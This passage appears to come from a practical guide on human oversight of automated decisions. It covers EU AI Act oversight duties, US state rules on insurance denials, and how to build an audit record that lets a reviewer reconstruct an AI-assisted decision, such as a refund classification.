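Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness, price their health insurance or screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output. Article 26 requires businesses that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

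An amending law postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 22 of the GDPR already applies.

Some US states have stricter rules for health insurance. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each case individually before an insurer denies a claim or prior authorization for lack of medical necessity. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from another source. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may decide that care isn't medically necessary, and software may not deny, delay or change care on those grounds.

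No confidence score is high enough to automate these denials, and approving a batch of them at once would not be an individual review. An insurer can still use a threshold for approvals only, so that software approves clear claims and a physician decides every possible denial.

### A record that lets someone reconstruct a decision

A name and a time show that someone opened a case, but not what she saw. Knight argues that most health plans can produce such a log entry, while far fewer can show the exact data, rules and recommendation at the time of the decision. The shop's record for the email about the double payment could look like this:

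| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | The email and the order data, as the model received them |
| Versions | Model, prompt, category list and refund rules in force that day |
| Output | "Refund request", raw score 0.86, corrected score 0.81 |
| Threshold | 0.90, with the date and the name of the person who approved it |
| Evidence shown | The highlighted sentence and the definition of "duplicate charge" |
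| Review | Reviewer's name, her first label, her final label, the reason and the time spent |
| Outcome | The action taken and any later complaint or correction |

*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the reviewer's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision. The business can then count how often reviewers abandoned a correct answer after seeing a wrong AI result. Lonkar also recommends recording which of four outcomes occurred: the reviewer corrected an error, accepted an error, changed a correct value or passed an unclear case to someone else. For an email handled automatically, the record has to state that nobody reviewed it and whether it was later included in an audit sample.

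The business needs to store the output itself because running the case again may not reproduce it. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and the vendor may have withdrawn the old version. For high-risk systems, the AI Act will require businesses to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. A customer may challenge a decision much later than that, so the business should match the storage period to the time limit for complaints and restrict access to the personal data in the records. It can test the records by asking an employee who had no part in an old case to explain the decision from the records alone.
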